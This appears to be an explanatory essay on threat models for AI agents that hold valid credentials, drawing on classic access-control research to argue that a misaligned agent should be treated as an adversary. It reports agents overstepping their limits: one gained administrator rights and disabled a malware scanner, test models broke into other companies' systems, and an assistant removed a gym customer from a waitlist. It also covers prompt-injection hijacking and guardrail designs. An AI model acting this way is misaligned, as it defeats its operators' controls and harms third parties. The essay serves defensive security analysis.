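# Threat models for AI agents that hold valid credentials and act against their operators

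## What a threat model is, and how software has figured in it

A threat model is a statement of what an organisation wants to protect, who it wants to protect it from, what those opponents can do, and which assumptions the defence depends on. Engineers write one before they choose defences, because a measure that stops one kind of opponent often doesn't stop another. For most of the history of computing, the opponents have been people, either outsiders who try to get in or insiders who do harm with legitimate access. Engineers treated software as something to protect or as a tool that people used.

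AI agents fit badly into that scheme. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on other systems as well as produce text. Organisations now give agents real credentials for ordinary tasks, and some agents have used that access to break into systems, disable defences or deceive people without an attacker directing them. A threat model for an agent therefore has to include the possibility that the software itself is the adversary. This requires some new ideas as well as some that are more than fifty years old.

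### The parts of a threat model

A company of two hundred people might have one payroll server that holds salaries and bank details and sends the bank a file of payments once a month. The assets are the salary records, the payment file, the log of changes and the server's ability to run on the right day. The security goals are what must stay true of those assets: only certain people see the salaries (confidentiality), nobody changes a salary or an account number without permission (integrity), and the wages go out on time (availability).

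An adversary is a party whose actions the defence must withstand, even when those actions are chosen to defeat it. Accidents differ because nobody chooses them, so a failing disk destroys the one file without a backup only by chance. Here the adversaries might be a criminal abroad who wants to redirect the wages and an accounts clerk who is curious about the director's pay. The criminal can send anything to the login page and can buy leaked passwords, but cannot walk into the server room. The clerk can log in and open every screen that clerks have.

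A trust boundary is a line in the system where the designers require a check on data or requests because they do not trust the other side. The payroll server has one between the internet and the login page, and another between the clerk's screen and the database.

Everything else goes under assumptions: the administrator is honest, the bank's systems work, the hardware computes correctly, and the payroll program does what its vendor documented. Wrong assumptions are hard to notice because nobody builds a defence against something they have assumed won't happen. Methods such as STRIDE, a checklist of threat types, help to fill in the rest of the model, but somebody still has to decide what to assume. An AI agent puts the assumption that the payroll program behaves as documented in doubt.

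### Credentials, permissions and the reference monitor

A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. Systems use credentials in two separate checks, authentication and authorisation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined authentication as verifying the identity of "a person (or other agent external to the protection system)" who makes a request. Authorisation is the decision whether an identified party may perform a given action on a given object. When the clerk types a password, the payroll server authenticates the clerk. When the clerk then tries to open the director's record, the server checks whether the clerk is authorised to do so, and may refuse.

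Saltzer and Schroeder called the party that holds permissions a principal and treated it as the unit of accountability. The system attributes every action taken under a principal's name to that principal, even if several people share the name. They also distinguished two ways to store permissions. A system can keep a list, for each object, of the principals who may use it, or it can issue unforgeable tickets, which they called capabilities, and let in whoever presents one. Many of the access tokens that companies now give to software work like tickets, because the server checks the token but does not verify who is presenting it.

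The component that checks every access is the reference monitor. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the idea for the US Air Force. Whenever a running program refers to data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the reference with what the user behind that program may do. Anderson drew the permissions as a matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program that acts) and a column for each object. For the payroll server a small part of it could look like this:

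| Subject | Salary records | Payment file | Change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | read, write | no access | no access |
| Payroll program | read | write | append |
| Auditor | read | read | read |

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that enforces such a matrix. It must be tamper-proof, it must run on every reference, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it meets the first two requirements. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting on a user program's request. (Later writers call a privileged program that someone tricks into misusing its authority a confused deputy.) Treating the whole operating system as the enforcement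 mechanism did not help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions and test teams had broken into it several times.

Anderson stated the concept's limits. It assumes that the system always identifies every user correctly, that the machines are physically secure, and that the communication lines are safe. Under these assumptions, the monitor determines whether a given subject may perform a given operation on a given object. The purpose of the request does not affect the decision.

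### What an AI agent consists of

The central part of an agent is the model, a neural network that takes in and produces text. Its instructions are also text, and consist of standing rules from the operator followed by the task. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent, gives it access and sets its task. An ordinary program surrounds the model and provides tools, which are functions for reading a file, querying a database, sending an email or running a command. The agent's memory is the text this program carries forward, either within one task or in notes saved for the next. The agent also holds credentials, which the tools present to other systems.

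A run starts when the surrounding program combines the instructions, the task and the memory into one text and passes it to the model. The model's output may contain a request to use a tool, for instance to look up an employee's bank details. The program executes the request with the stored credential, adds the result to the text and passes the longer text back to the model for the next step. This repeats until the output contains no more requests or the run reaches a limit. A long task can take hundreds of steps. Nobody writes the sequence in advance, and each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

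The model has no identity on the network until someone supplies one. The operator can create an account for the agent, which gives it its own row in the access matrix. An employee can lend it a token, in which case the payroll server attributes the agent's requests to the employee unless the token records the delegation. The agent may also run on a machine where keys are already stored in files and settings, and its tools can use any of them, including ones that nobody meant to give it. In each case the reference monitor works as designed, finding a valid subject and looking up its row.

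### Hostile programs from 1972 to 1984

*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) dates the US military's distinctive concern with computer security to the time-sharing systems of the 1960s, which let many people use one machine at once. Before that, Anderson explained, a computer served one user at a time, and operators could isolate each job and guard it according to the secrecy of its data. On shared machines, the Air Force maintained security by clearing every user for the most secret material the machine held. This removed the insider threat "by definition", but it was expensive, and the Air Force wanted people with different clearances, or none, to work on the same system.

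Anderson's panel therefore assumed a malicious user, meaning someone with legitimate access who can write and run programs and who tries to defeat the controls. Commercial designers had presumed that violations were accidents and built their controls to contain accidents. Anderson wrote that the term "malicious user" avoided futile arguments about motive, since the defence did not need to tell a foreign agent from a disgruntled employee. An appendix on attacks describes programs that search unerased storage for leftover data, where each step is an ordinary request for space or an ordinary read. It says that an operating system generally cannot determine a programmer's intent from such a sequence of actions.

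The same appendix describes the Trojan horse and credits the idea to D. J. Edwards, a panel member from the National Security Agency. Someone offers the operators of a system a program so useful that they run it even though they did not produce it. A text editor is ideal because it has to open users' files anyway and can copy them while it edits. Anderson called this the quintessence of the malicious threat. It introduces software with valid access into the threat model as a hostile component, though one that works for somebody else.

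Testing did little to reassure the panel. Teams of hired attackers had succeeded against every system they tried, and Anderson pointed out that even if a team found nothing, the system's security would still be unknown, because the result depends on how good the team is.

A year later Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run an untrusted program on private data. A customer gives data to a service, which is a program that belongs to someone else. Even if the service can access only what the customer grants, it can still do two kinds of harm. It may not perform as advertised, in which case the customer has the wrong output as evidence. It may also leak the data to the service's owner, which generally leaves no sign, and the confinement problem is how to prevent such leaks.

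The service could leak the data in many ways. It could keep the data in its own memory until the service's owner calls it, store the data in a file that the owner can read, or send a message. It could encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner must see. It could also vary its load on the machine so that another program notices the slowdown. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, meaning one not intended to carry information at all. Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would be sufficient, but he judged it impractical. As a workable alternative, he proposed that any program the confined one calls must be either trusted or confined, and that the customer must determine everything the confined program feeds into legitimate and covert channels. Where that takes too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on how much leaks.

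Lampson assumed that a confined program has no memory from one call to the next, which was easy to arrange at the time. An agent with saved notes does not meet that condition, and an agent with tools is designed to call other programs.

The best-known formal answer to untrusted programs came from D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula at the MITRE Corporation. Their model assigns a security level to every subject and object. A level consists of a classification, such as Secret, and a set of categories, and one level dominates another if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. In the version that Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out, each subject S also has a current level L(S). A condition called the *-property ("star property") then ties that level to the level L(O) of every object O that S has open:

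- if S reads O, L(S) dominates L(O);
- if S appends to O without reading it, L(O) dominates L(S);
- if S has full write access to O, which includes reading it, the levels are equal.

Whatever S is reading therefore lies at or below L(S), and whatever it is writing lies at or above L(S), so information can only move up or stay level.

A program may need restraining even when its user is cleared to read everything involved, because the user may not know what the program does. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* explains that ordinary operating systems could keep users' programs apart but could not stop someone with a Secret clearance from using a Trojan horse to trick a Top Secret user into releasing Top Secret data. Multicians, a website on the history of the Multics operating system, gives the same reason for the rules against writing down. Bell argues more broadly that a subject reading a high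 file while writing a low one might put the contents of the first into the second, and the system could then no longer track where its secrets were. The 1974 text mentions mistakes, side effects and bugs as causes. It exempts a subject from the rule only if someone has demonstrated that the subject will not mix levels in this way.

Of the defences in the early literature, this rule comes closest to suiting agents, because it takes effect whether or not anyone meant harm. But it protects secrets and little else. A payroll program that complies with the *-property can still double a salary or delete a log at its own level. The rule also doesn't close every leak. The Multicians account describes a channel through memory management that carried short messages about as fast as electronic mail, even though the sender and receiver each did only what the rules allowed.

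Saltzer and Schroeder gathered this experience into eight design principles, which they offered as warnings because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws:

- keep the mechanism small;
- refuse access unless a rule grants it;
- check every access;
- do not rely on keeping the design secret;
- where possible require two separate keys;
- give each program and user only the permissions the job needs (least privilege);
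- share as little machinery between users as possible;
- make protection easy for people to use correctly.

They added two principles from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. The first is the work factor, the effort needed to get round a mechanism compared with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities, which is a fair obstacle to a person typing at a terminal, but a machine that tries a million a second can go through them all in under half a second. The second is to record break-ins reliably instead of preventing them, but a clever attacker can undo the record.

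The last of these texts, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), is a lecture by one of the creators of Unix. It describes an altered compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into something a machine can run. The compiler inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program, and it inserted the same alteration into every new copy of itself. The source code of both programs could then be clean. Thompson called the miscompilation a Trojan horse because it was deliberate, and remarked that it would otherwise be called a bug, although the machine behaves identically in both cases. He concluded that nobody can trust code they did not wholly write themselves, and the lecture's abstract suggests that trust in the people who wrote the software may matter more than any statement about the program.

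### Where an agent differs

Security researchers have long assumed that software can be hostile, but they also assumed that a person was behind it. Lampson's service leaks data to its owner, and the leak would be pointless if nobody collected the data. Edwards's text editor copies files because its author wrote it to do so, and it will copy them the same way every time. Anyone who suspects such a program can ask who wrote it and what it contains. Both questions have answers, although Thompson showed that the second can be hard to answer.

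Nobody intends the harm that Bell's bug causes. When the reference monitor refuses a write, a buggy program stops or sends the same request again, without trying another way to make the write.

An agent can cause harm that nobody intended, and refusing it access may not stop it. The operator set an ordinary task, and the developer trained a model to complete tasks. If a missing permission blocks one way of finishing, the model may next produce another way that nobody foresaw, which may include new code that the agent's tools then run. In this respect the agent is much more like Anderson's user at the terminal than like the text editor. The payroll company's threat model, however, includes the agent among its assumptions, as it did the payroll program.

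A model's weights, the numbers that training produced, also normally stay the same during a run, and identical input with identical random choices would give identical output. This does not help a reviewer much. Someone who inspects a text editor can in principle find every instruction that opens a file, but the weights contain no such instruction. The model uses them to turn whatever text it receives, including results from live systems, into a next step, so a reviewer would have to consider every situation the agent might meet.

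Hostile software that makes choices at run time is not wholly new. Criminals steer malicious programs remotely, and some worms branch according to what they find on a machine. In both cases a person supplies the choices, live or in advance. A hijacked agent likewise has a familiar kind of adversary, an outsider who steers it, for instance through instructions hidden in text that the agent reads. The texts from 1972 to 1984 have no counterpart to the misaligned agent, which acts against its operator's intent with no outsider steering it.

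Defences that don't depend on motive carry over fairly well to AI agents. A reference monitor restricts an agent as firmly as it restricts a spy, so long as the access matrix gives the agent no permission that the operator would refuse a spy. Defences that rely on trusting the software's author carry over badly, because a model's developers can be competent and honest, as Thompson would have us check, and still be unable to list what the model will do with write access to the salary records. When the payroll company replaces its clerk with an agent, it can no longer assume that the software does what the vendor documented, because the vendor never documented the steps the agent would take.

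## When an AI agent counts as an adversary

An AI agent counts as an adversary when the operator's defences must work even if the agent takes the action most likely to get past them. Whoever writes the threat model decides whether to treat the agent this way, and doesn't need an opinion on whether a language model wants things.

It is hard to avoid treating software as an adversary once it can do harm with permissions it has or could obtain, and chooses its own next step. A chatbot without tools doesn't meet the first condition, because it can't switch anything off. A script that sends a payment file at six every evening doesn't meet the second, because it won't look for a way round an obstacle. Software can choose its next step without having intentions. A chess program chooses moves this way, and its opponent is still wise to assume they will be good.

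Governments have begun to list this risk separately. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes attacks on models, backdoors planted in models, and the risk that "the behavior of uncompromised models may nonetheless pose a threat". Joint guidance from security agencies in five countries also covers both threats to agents and risks from the agents' own behaviour, according to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* page.

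### One log, five causes

Suppose the payroll company's agent is assigned to send the monthly payment file to the bank. One evening the log shows that the agent's account switched off the server's malware scanner and then copied the file to a storage site outside the company. At least five causes could produce exactly this record.

| Cause | What happened | Remedy for that cause |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A bug in the program around the model sent commands meant for a test server to the live one | Fix the bug and test the program |
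| Misuse by the user | A clerk who wanted the file told the agent to do both things | Limit what the agent does for each user; discipline the clerk |
| Hijacking | An invoice that the agent read contained an outsider's hidden instructions | Keep outside text from steering the tools |
| Misread instructions | The task said to stop whatever was slowing the server and to put the file "in the usual place", and the agent followed a reading nobody meant | Rewrite the task |
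| Misalignment | The task was clear, but the scanner was holding the file and the deadline was close, so the agent found another way to deliver it | Change the model, or stop using it for this task |

The last two rows are the hardest to tell apart. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* quotes an example from the five-country guidance, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots. That would exceed the operator's remit, which covers only means the operator would accept, even if the unacceptable ones aren't written down, since nobody can list them all. One could still call it a misreading, because the task never mentioned updates. In practice, the difference shows up after somebody corrects the text, when a misreading ends but a misaligned agent may switch to another unwanted method that the correction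 didn't mention.

Several defences work the same way in every row because they restrict or record the action whatever its cause. If the agent's account has no control over the scanner, and the agent can't get an account that does, the scanner stays on. If the server can connect only to the bank, the copy fails. If a separate machine keeps the log, the company can at least find out what happened. Most of these defences are old. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST's notice that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

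The cause affects how thoroughly the company has to apply its security controls. A bug that sends stray commands will almost never find an administrator's password in a forgotten file and use it correctly, but a thieving clerk, an outsider or an agent looking for another route might well do so.

It also affects how the company responds. The agent's account appears in the log in all five cases, so to tell them apart, investigators need the clerk's request, the full text that the model received and the version of the program around the model. If an invoice caused the action, removing it and blocking others like it may solve the problem. If nobody steered the agent, blocking the route it took leaves the task unfinished, and the agent may find another route on the next run.

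### Attack vector and threat actor

Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, has terms for two of these causes in *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (2026). The hijacked agent is an "attack vector", meaning that an attacker exploits it, for instance through prompt injection, to reach systems that the attacker could not reach directly. The misaligned agent is a "threat actor", meaning that it takes significant offensive actions against its owner that neither its designers nor an attacker directed.

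The terms "vector" and "adversary" fit single actions better than whole agents. In one of Irregular's experiments, a malicious user asked a backup agent to download a file that was malware. The user didn't mention security software. When the scanner blocked the download, the agent in one run obtained administrator rights and switched the scanner off. The agent was the attacker's vector when it tried to download the file, but it was an adversary when it disabled the scanner, which Irregular says was entirely the agent's decision. A company that had prepared only for hijacking would have looked for a hidden instruction to disable the scanner and found none.

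The planted backdoor that NIST describes fits neither term well. It is closer to the text editor in Edwards's example, because someone built in the harmful behaviour beforehand and the remedy starts with the supplier.

### From random faults to adaptive choices

The argument for modelling agents as adversaries runs as follows:

1. A defence that is good enough against random faults can fail against actions that somebody or something selects in response to it.
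2. AI agents select actions in response to obstacles, and security controls are among the obstacles they meet.
3. Defences around an agent therefore have to withstand actions selected in response to them, which is what it means to model the agent as an adversary.

None of the steps mentions intentions. A person who thinks that language models have no goals at all can accept all three.

A small calculation illustrates the first premise. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe processors that sign their messages, so that a broken processor can't pass off its output as another's. A message is a whole number M smaller than P, where P is a power of two. Each processor has a secret odd number K, and its signature on M is the remainder when P divides M × K:

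S(M) = M × K mod P

A processor that fails at random has about a 1/P chance of producing the right signature for another processor's message. If P is 2³², the chance is roughly one in 4.3 billion, which is low enough for most machines.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" then considers a faulty processor guided by a "malicious intelligence", and says that designing the signature now becomes a problem for cryptography. If P = 16 and K = 5, the message 3 has the signature 15. Anyone who sees this pair can work out that 5 is the only number that turns 3 into 15 modulo 16, and can then use it to sign any message. Making P larger doesn't help, because the same division works for every odd message. The figure of one in 4.3 billion is correct only for processors that guess.

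The second premise rests on evidence from experiments such as Irregular's and from the incidents of 2026. Agents don't always behave this way. In the backup experiment, the agent was quite likely to give up once the scanner had blocked the file. But even when the behaviour is rare, it differs from a random fault because it is aimed at the control that blocked the agent. If one blocked task in a hundred led to a search for a way round, a company whose agents met a thousand blocks a month should expect about ten such searches.

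The last step of the argument is the weakest. A full adversary would do whatever causes the most harm, but an agent that works around obstacles to finish a payroll run has no obvious reason to plant a backdoor or leak salaries through a covert channel. Perhaps the operator needs to plan only for actions that help finish the task. Some operators could reasonably leave out covert channels for this reason, but it helps much less with ordinary controls. A scanner, a spending limit or a monitor that halts suspicious runs could each block a task, and nobody can list in advance which ones will. For those controls, it is safer to assume that the agent will act as a full adversary.

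### An older worst case without malice

Engineers have made this kind of assumption before, about components without motives. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that a faulty processor can defeat any traditional three-processor method by sending different information to the other two. People used to assume that a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor because the two good ones would outvote it.

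"The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) retells the problem as a story about generals. A commander sends two lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, and any one of the three may be a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 says he received "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. Adding a fourth general makes the problem solvable. The three lieutenants tell each other which order they received and follow the majority, so one traitor can no longer make the loyal lieutenants act differently. If a sender can put anything in a message, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, including the traitors.

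Traitors in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* "may do anything they wish", and the method has to work regardless. Yet the faults Lamport and colleagues had in mind include mundane ones. A failing input device can put a marginal voltage on a wire, which one processor reads as 0 and another as 1. The processors then have conflicting information, as they would from a traitor. Even the treachery was mostly a matter of naming, since Lamport says in a later note that the main reason for writing the paper was to give the problem its new name.

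Guarding against the worst case takes many more messages. With four generals and one traitor, the method takes nine messages, while a plain order takes three. With seven generals and two traitors, it takes 156. Lamport and colleagues conclude that the only way to reduce the number is to assume something about how components fail, for instance that a computer may stop responding but will never respond wrongly. They say designers can't make such assumptions when a system needs extremely high reliability.

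The comparison with agents has limits. The theorem allows for up to m faulty components, but several agents that run on the same model may all go wrong at the same obstacle, so any small m is hard to justify. The generals also need to agree on a plan, while an operator mostly needs to stop certain actions. Threat models for agents can still follow the practice of dropping assumptions about how a component fails and acknowledging the trade-offs.

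### Three objections

Many engineers dislike the word "adversary" because it suggests malice. In IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*, several of the company's staff discuss tests at AI developers in which models got into other organisations' systems. "This is not evil AI," says Bri Kopecki, who blames missing groundwork and rules. The article adds that researchers had given the models offensive goals and reduced their safeguards. Such tests are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent with an office task would do the same.

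The agent's motive doesn't settle what the defences should be. Anderson's panel wrote about a "malicious user" to avoid arguing about motive, and the organisations that the models broke into needed protection whether the cause was evil or poor groundwork. One of Kopecki's colleagues, Gabe Goodhart, says the models "are getting very good at finding all the cracks", which is roughly the second premise. The word "adversary" does carry a risk, because people who hear it may search the logs for signs of hostility and relax when they find only a diligent agent finishing its work.

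A more serious objection is that defending against every agent as if it were a spy could take so much work that many useful deployments never happen. The generals' 156 messages give this objection some support. But the work needed depends on what the agent can reach. An agent that answers questions from the staff handbook needs very little defence, even if we assume it is hostile, because it can do little harm. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks, which also reduces the work of defending against them.

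Checking each action also takes little computing time. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, measured an average of roughly 5 to 15 microseconds per decision, while an agent's action typically takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds. The test used a simulated agent and simulated enforcement, so the measurement covers only the decision itself. Lost usefulness is probably a bigger drawback. Tallam cites a result for CaMeL, a design that stops untrusted data from steering an agent's program, in which agents completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 84% without it. A payroll department could probably accept that reduction, but a team that uses agents for quick experiments might not. An operator who finds the loss too great can still relax an assumption, provided the threat model states it openly.

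Another objection is that agents only copy engineers who cut corners. Many engineers have borrowed an administrator's password or briefly switched off a scanner, and models learn from what people write. Irregular offers a related explanation, that the security knowledge in agents' training data often leads them to investigate an "access denied" message as a security researcher would, whereas a typical employee would stop.

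This explanation may well be right, but an agent that gets round controls is no safer because it is copying engineers. An engineer who does the same also belongs in a threat model, as an insider. Companies tolerate such engineers partly because they usually know which shortcuts colleagues will forgive, and because a manager can speak to them the next day. The five-country guidance that ITPro quotes warns that governance mechanisms designed for people don't always work for autonomous agents.

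### Where recent designs place the model

Security papers from 2026 differ on whether to place the language model inside the trust boundary. *Secure-CUA* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer through its screen, treats the model's parameters, the browser and the operating system as trusted. Its adversary controls third-party content on the screen, such as text and buttons. The paper acknowledges that a trusted model can still make wrong decisions about this content. This threat model covers hijacked agents but not misaligned ones.

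Tallam's architecture puts a policy engine, called the "reasoning plane", inside the trust boundary. The term does not refer to the language model. For each action that an agent proposes, the engine checks who delegated authority to the agent, what the agent plans, and what it has already done in the session. The company's network, identity, endpoint and data controls then carry out the engine's decision. For example, if an agent has read a confidential file, the engine can block it from sending a message outside the company, even though the engine would allow either action alone.

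The language model is subject to this engine and has no part in its decisions. Still, Tallam's list of adversaries includes an agent only if it is "compromised, misconfigured, or operating under a manipulated delegation". Tallam treats the model's alignment as out of scope because the engine blocks a forbidden action whatever led to it. This reasoning holds for actions beyond the agent's authority, but Tallam acknowledges that the architecture won't improve an agent whose permitted proposals are poor.

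Leaving out misalignment also matters for the engine's earliest check, which Tallam considers the most valuable. This check examines the agent's plan before anything happens. Because the model produces that plan, it may not reliably describe what the agent will do if the agent is an adversary. The engine then has to rely mostly on its later check of the action itself.

Other designs place the model outside the trust boundary but still assume a human attacker. *aiAuthZ* (2026) runs its checks on machines for which the agent holds no credentials and treats the model as "an untrusted emitter of requests", but its attacker is someone who plants text for the model to read. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) assumes such an attacker fully controls the agent's behaviour. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) treats the agent's process as fully untrusted and assumes nothing about the model's training or alignment.

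Following this reasoning, Fokou's test leaves out the model and sends 280 hostile tool requests straight to the system that checks them. In its default configuration, that system blocked 98.9% of the requests. It is sensible to test the checks as if the agent were already hostile, but a set of prepared requests is closer to the random fault in the first premise than to the adaptive opponent. An agent that sees which requests fail can concentrate on the 1.1% that get through.

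The bluntest position is that of Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, who name the model itself as the adversary and assume that it is either "fully penetrated or inherently misaligned". Their adversary knows every action available to it, the rules it must not break and the logic that checks them. It can falsify the context in which others judge its actions, split a harmful plan into steps that look harmless one at a time, and try to change the rules themselves. It can't act on the outside world except through the checker, and it can't alter the checker or its rules. (The paper also calls the trusted part "completely opaque" to the adversary, which is hard to square with full knowledge of its logic. Presumably the agent can't look inside the running checker.)

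This covers both hijacking and misalignment, without requiring anyone to determine which has occurred. But Wu and colleagues exclude leaks through side channels, so much of Lampson's confinement problem remains. They also describe a superhuman adversary while assuming that the checker has no flaw it could exploit. An operator needs more evidence for that assumption as the agent becomes more capable.

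For the payroll agent, Wu and colleagues' list of abilities is a reasonable starting point for any control on payments, with or without the superhuman abilities. Secure-CUA's assumption would be hard to defend there because it takes for granted what is in doubt.

### Harm to the operator and harm to others

Irregular's threat actor takes action against its owner, and most of these designs protect the organisation that runs the agent. An agent can also serve its operator in ways that disadvantage other people. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the removal.

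The user got the classes and lost nothing. The assistant harmed the gym, by breaking its booking rules, and the customer who lost a place. If the user had approved of the method, the assistant would not have been misaligned, because it would have acted as its operator wished. But both the assistant and the user would still have been adversaries from the gym's point of view.

A single run can also harm both the operator and a third party. In the OpenAI test that IBM's staff discussed, the models moved through OpenAI's research systems before they broke into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

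To the gym, the assistant is an outsider, and why it misbehaves matters little to the defence. The booking system should enforce its own rules and let customers change only their own entries, as it should against a dishonest human. The gym can't see the assistant's task, reduce its permissions elsewhere or switch it off. The user can do all three, but has less reason to because the damage affects someone else. An operator who wants to prevent such harm therefore has to include other people's systems in what the threat model protects, even where the operator would lose nothing by leaving them out.

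## Why a valid credential does not show a valid purpose

A valid credential lets a server identify who is making a request and look up what that party may do, but it doesn't show why the agent is making the request or what the agent will do with the answer. Anderson's reference monitor did not use purpose to decide whether to allow access, and most access controls still don't.

### Permitted steps and acceptable sequences

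An agent that answers customers' complaints by email has permission to read any of the company's 10,000 customer records, because any customer might complain, and to send email, because it has to reply. If it reads all 10,000 records and emails them to an outside address, the rules allow every read and the email, so the access control works as designed but does not prevent the leak.

Let P be the set of permitted triples (subject, object, action), which is Anderson's matrix written out as a list. Let I be the set of action sequences that the operator would accept. A reference monitor checks one triple at a time, so it guarantees that each step lies in P. If P* stands for all the sequences that an agent can build from steps in P, the monitor guarantees that

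run ∈ P*

while the operator wants

run ∈ I.

Choosing P more carefully doesn't close this gap. Let *a* be reading customer 17's record and *b* be mailing customer 42. The operator needs *a* when customer 17 complains and *b* when customer 42 does, but doesn't want the agent to read record 17 and mail its contents to customer 42. Any P that allows both useful runs contains *a* and *b*, so P* contains *a* followed by *b*. To rule out the leak, the operator would have to remove one of the two steps and give up the job that needs it. The triple for *b* also doesn't include the text of the mail, so the agent can send any of 10,000 records to any of 10,000 customers. Only 10,000 of those 100 million pairings send customers their own record.

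A control gets closer to I if it remembers earlier steps, as Tallam's policy engine does. But a blanket rule against outside mail after reading a customer record would block the complaints work as well as the leak. In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the acceptable sequences from examples. During a trial period, users give the agent ordinary tasks while a monitor records its tool calls. The system then builds a graph with a link from one tool to another only if the second directly followed the first in at least one recorded run. It also learns what inputs each tool normally receives, and can generalise them to a pattern such as "any address at this company". Afterwards, it raises an alarm or stops the agent when a call fits neither the graph nor the patterns. In tests on two agent applications, it detected malicious and misleading inputs while the agents'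 normal work continued.

This should catch a leak whose steps are unusual for the agent. But the complaints agent's most common sequence is to read a record and then send mail, and the learned pattern has to allow mail to every customer's address. A useful rule would have to tie the address to the record the agent has just read. The method also assumes that nothing goes wrong during the trial period, and a legitimate task that nobody tried during that period will later look like a violation.

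### The confused deputy

A program with no bad intent can also misuse its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The standard account is Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users who ran Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the language, so it had permission to write in its own directory, where the statistics file was stored. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing file.

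Hardy rejected the obvious repairs. Blocking all debugging output to that directory would stop users who might have a good reason to put it there. Blocking the billing file by name would mean changing the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct until the programmers added the licence. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to specify which it was using.

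Security engineers use the term ambient authority for permissions that apply to every request a program makes, whether or not the request needs them. Tymshare first added a system call that let a compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

Hardy preferred to solve the problem with capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder had described. A capability both identifies an object and permits its use. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the output file. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass, and knowing the file's name wouldn't help. Hardy's company had developed a capability-based system, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and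 confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different.

The program that receives complaints could give the agent one capability for a customer's record and another for sending mail to that customer. This removes the confusion over whose authority the agent is using, but it helps less if the agent is misaligned. Tymshare's compiler would have used the right authority if it had been able to specify which one to use. An agent that holds capabilities for all the records and for outside mail can use each as intended and still leak the data. Capabilities are still useful because the agent starts with no authority except what somebody chose to give it.

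### Four ways to hold a credential

A server usually accepts a credential without any information about how the agent got it. Agents commonly get credentials in four ways, and "legitimate" means something different in each.

The operator may issue a credential in the agent's own name. In that case, someone has decided that this agent should have these permissions, and the log records the agent's actions under its name, so only the purpose of those actions is in doubt. The complaints agent uses this kind of credential to leak the records.

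Often an employee shares their own credential with an agent instead. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, says that people commonly give agents their own passwords, or run agents on their own machines under their own accounts. The permissions are legitimate, but the company granted them to the employee, who may have had no right to pass them on. The agent's work looks like the employee's in the log. For example, a company may let a clerk open every salary record because it trusts the clerk not to browse. If the clerk shares that login with an agent, software that nobody has assessed can open the same records.

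An agent may also find a credential that somebody left exposed. NIST mentions unprotected keys in configuration files and logs, and warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find an orphaned credential and use it to gain more. A found key is valid only in that the server accepts it. Nobody decided that the agent should have it, and the agent's row in the access matrix doesn't include the resources the key gives access to.

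An agent with enough access can create a credential, for instance by adding an account. The credential may look just like one the operator issued, since the right system produced it for a party with permission to ask, even though the agent decided to create it. Permission to create credentials also lets the agent change P. Its reach, meaning everything it could bring about with its permissions, therefore includes whatever it could grant itself.

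### Permissions for one task at a time

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege makes P smaller. It works best when the task is a single job rather than a whole role. Suppose an agent handling a complaint from customer 17 may only read record 17 and mail customer 17. Every sequence it can build then consists of those two actions. Some of these sequences are still unwanted, such as sending the same reply five hundred times, but the agent can't leak 10,000 records with these permissions.

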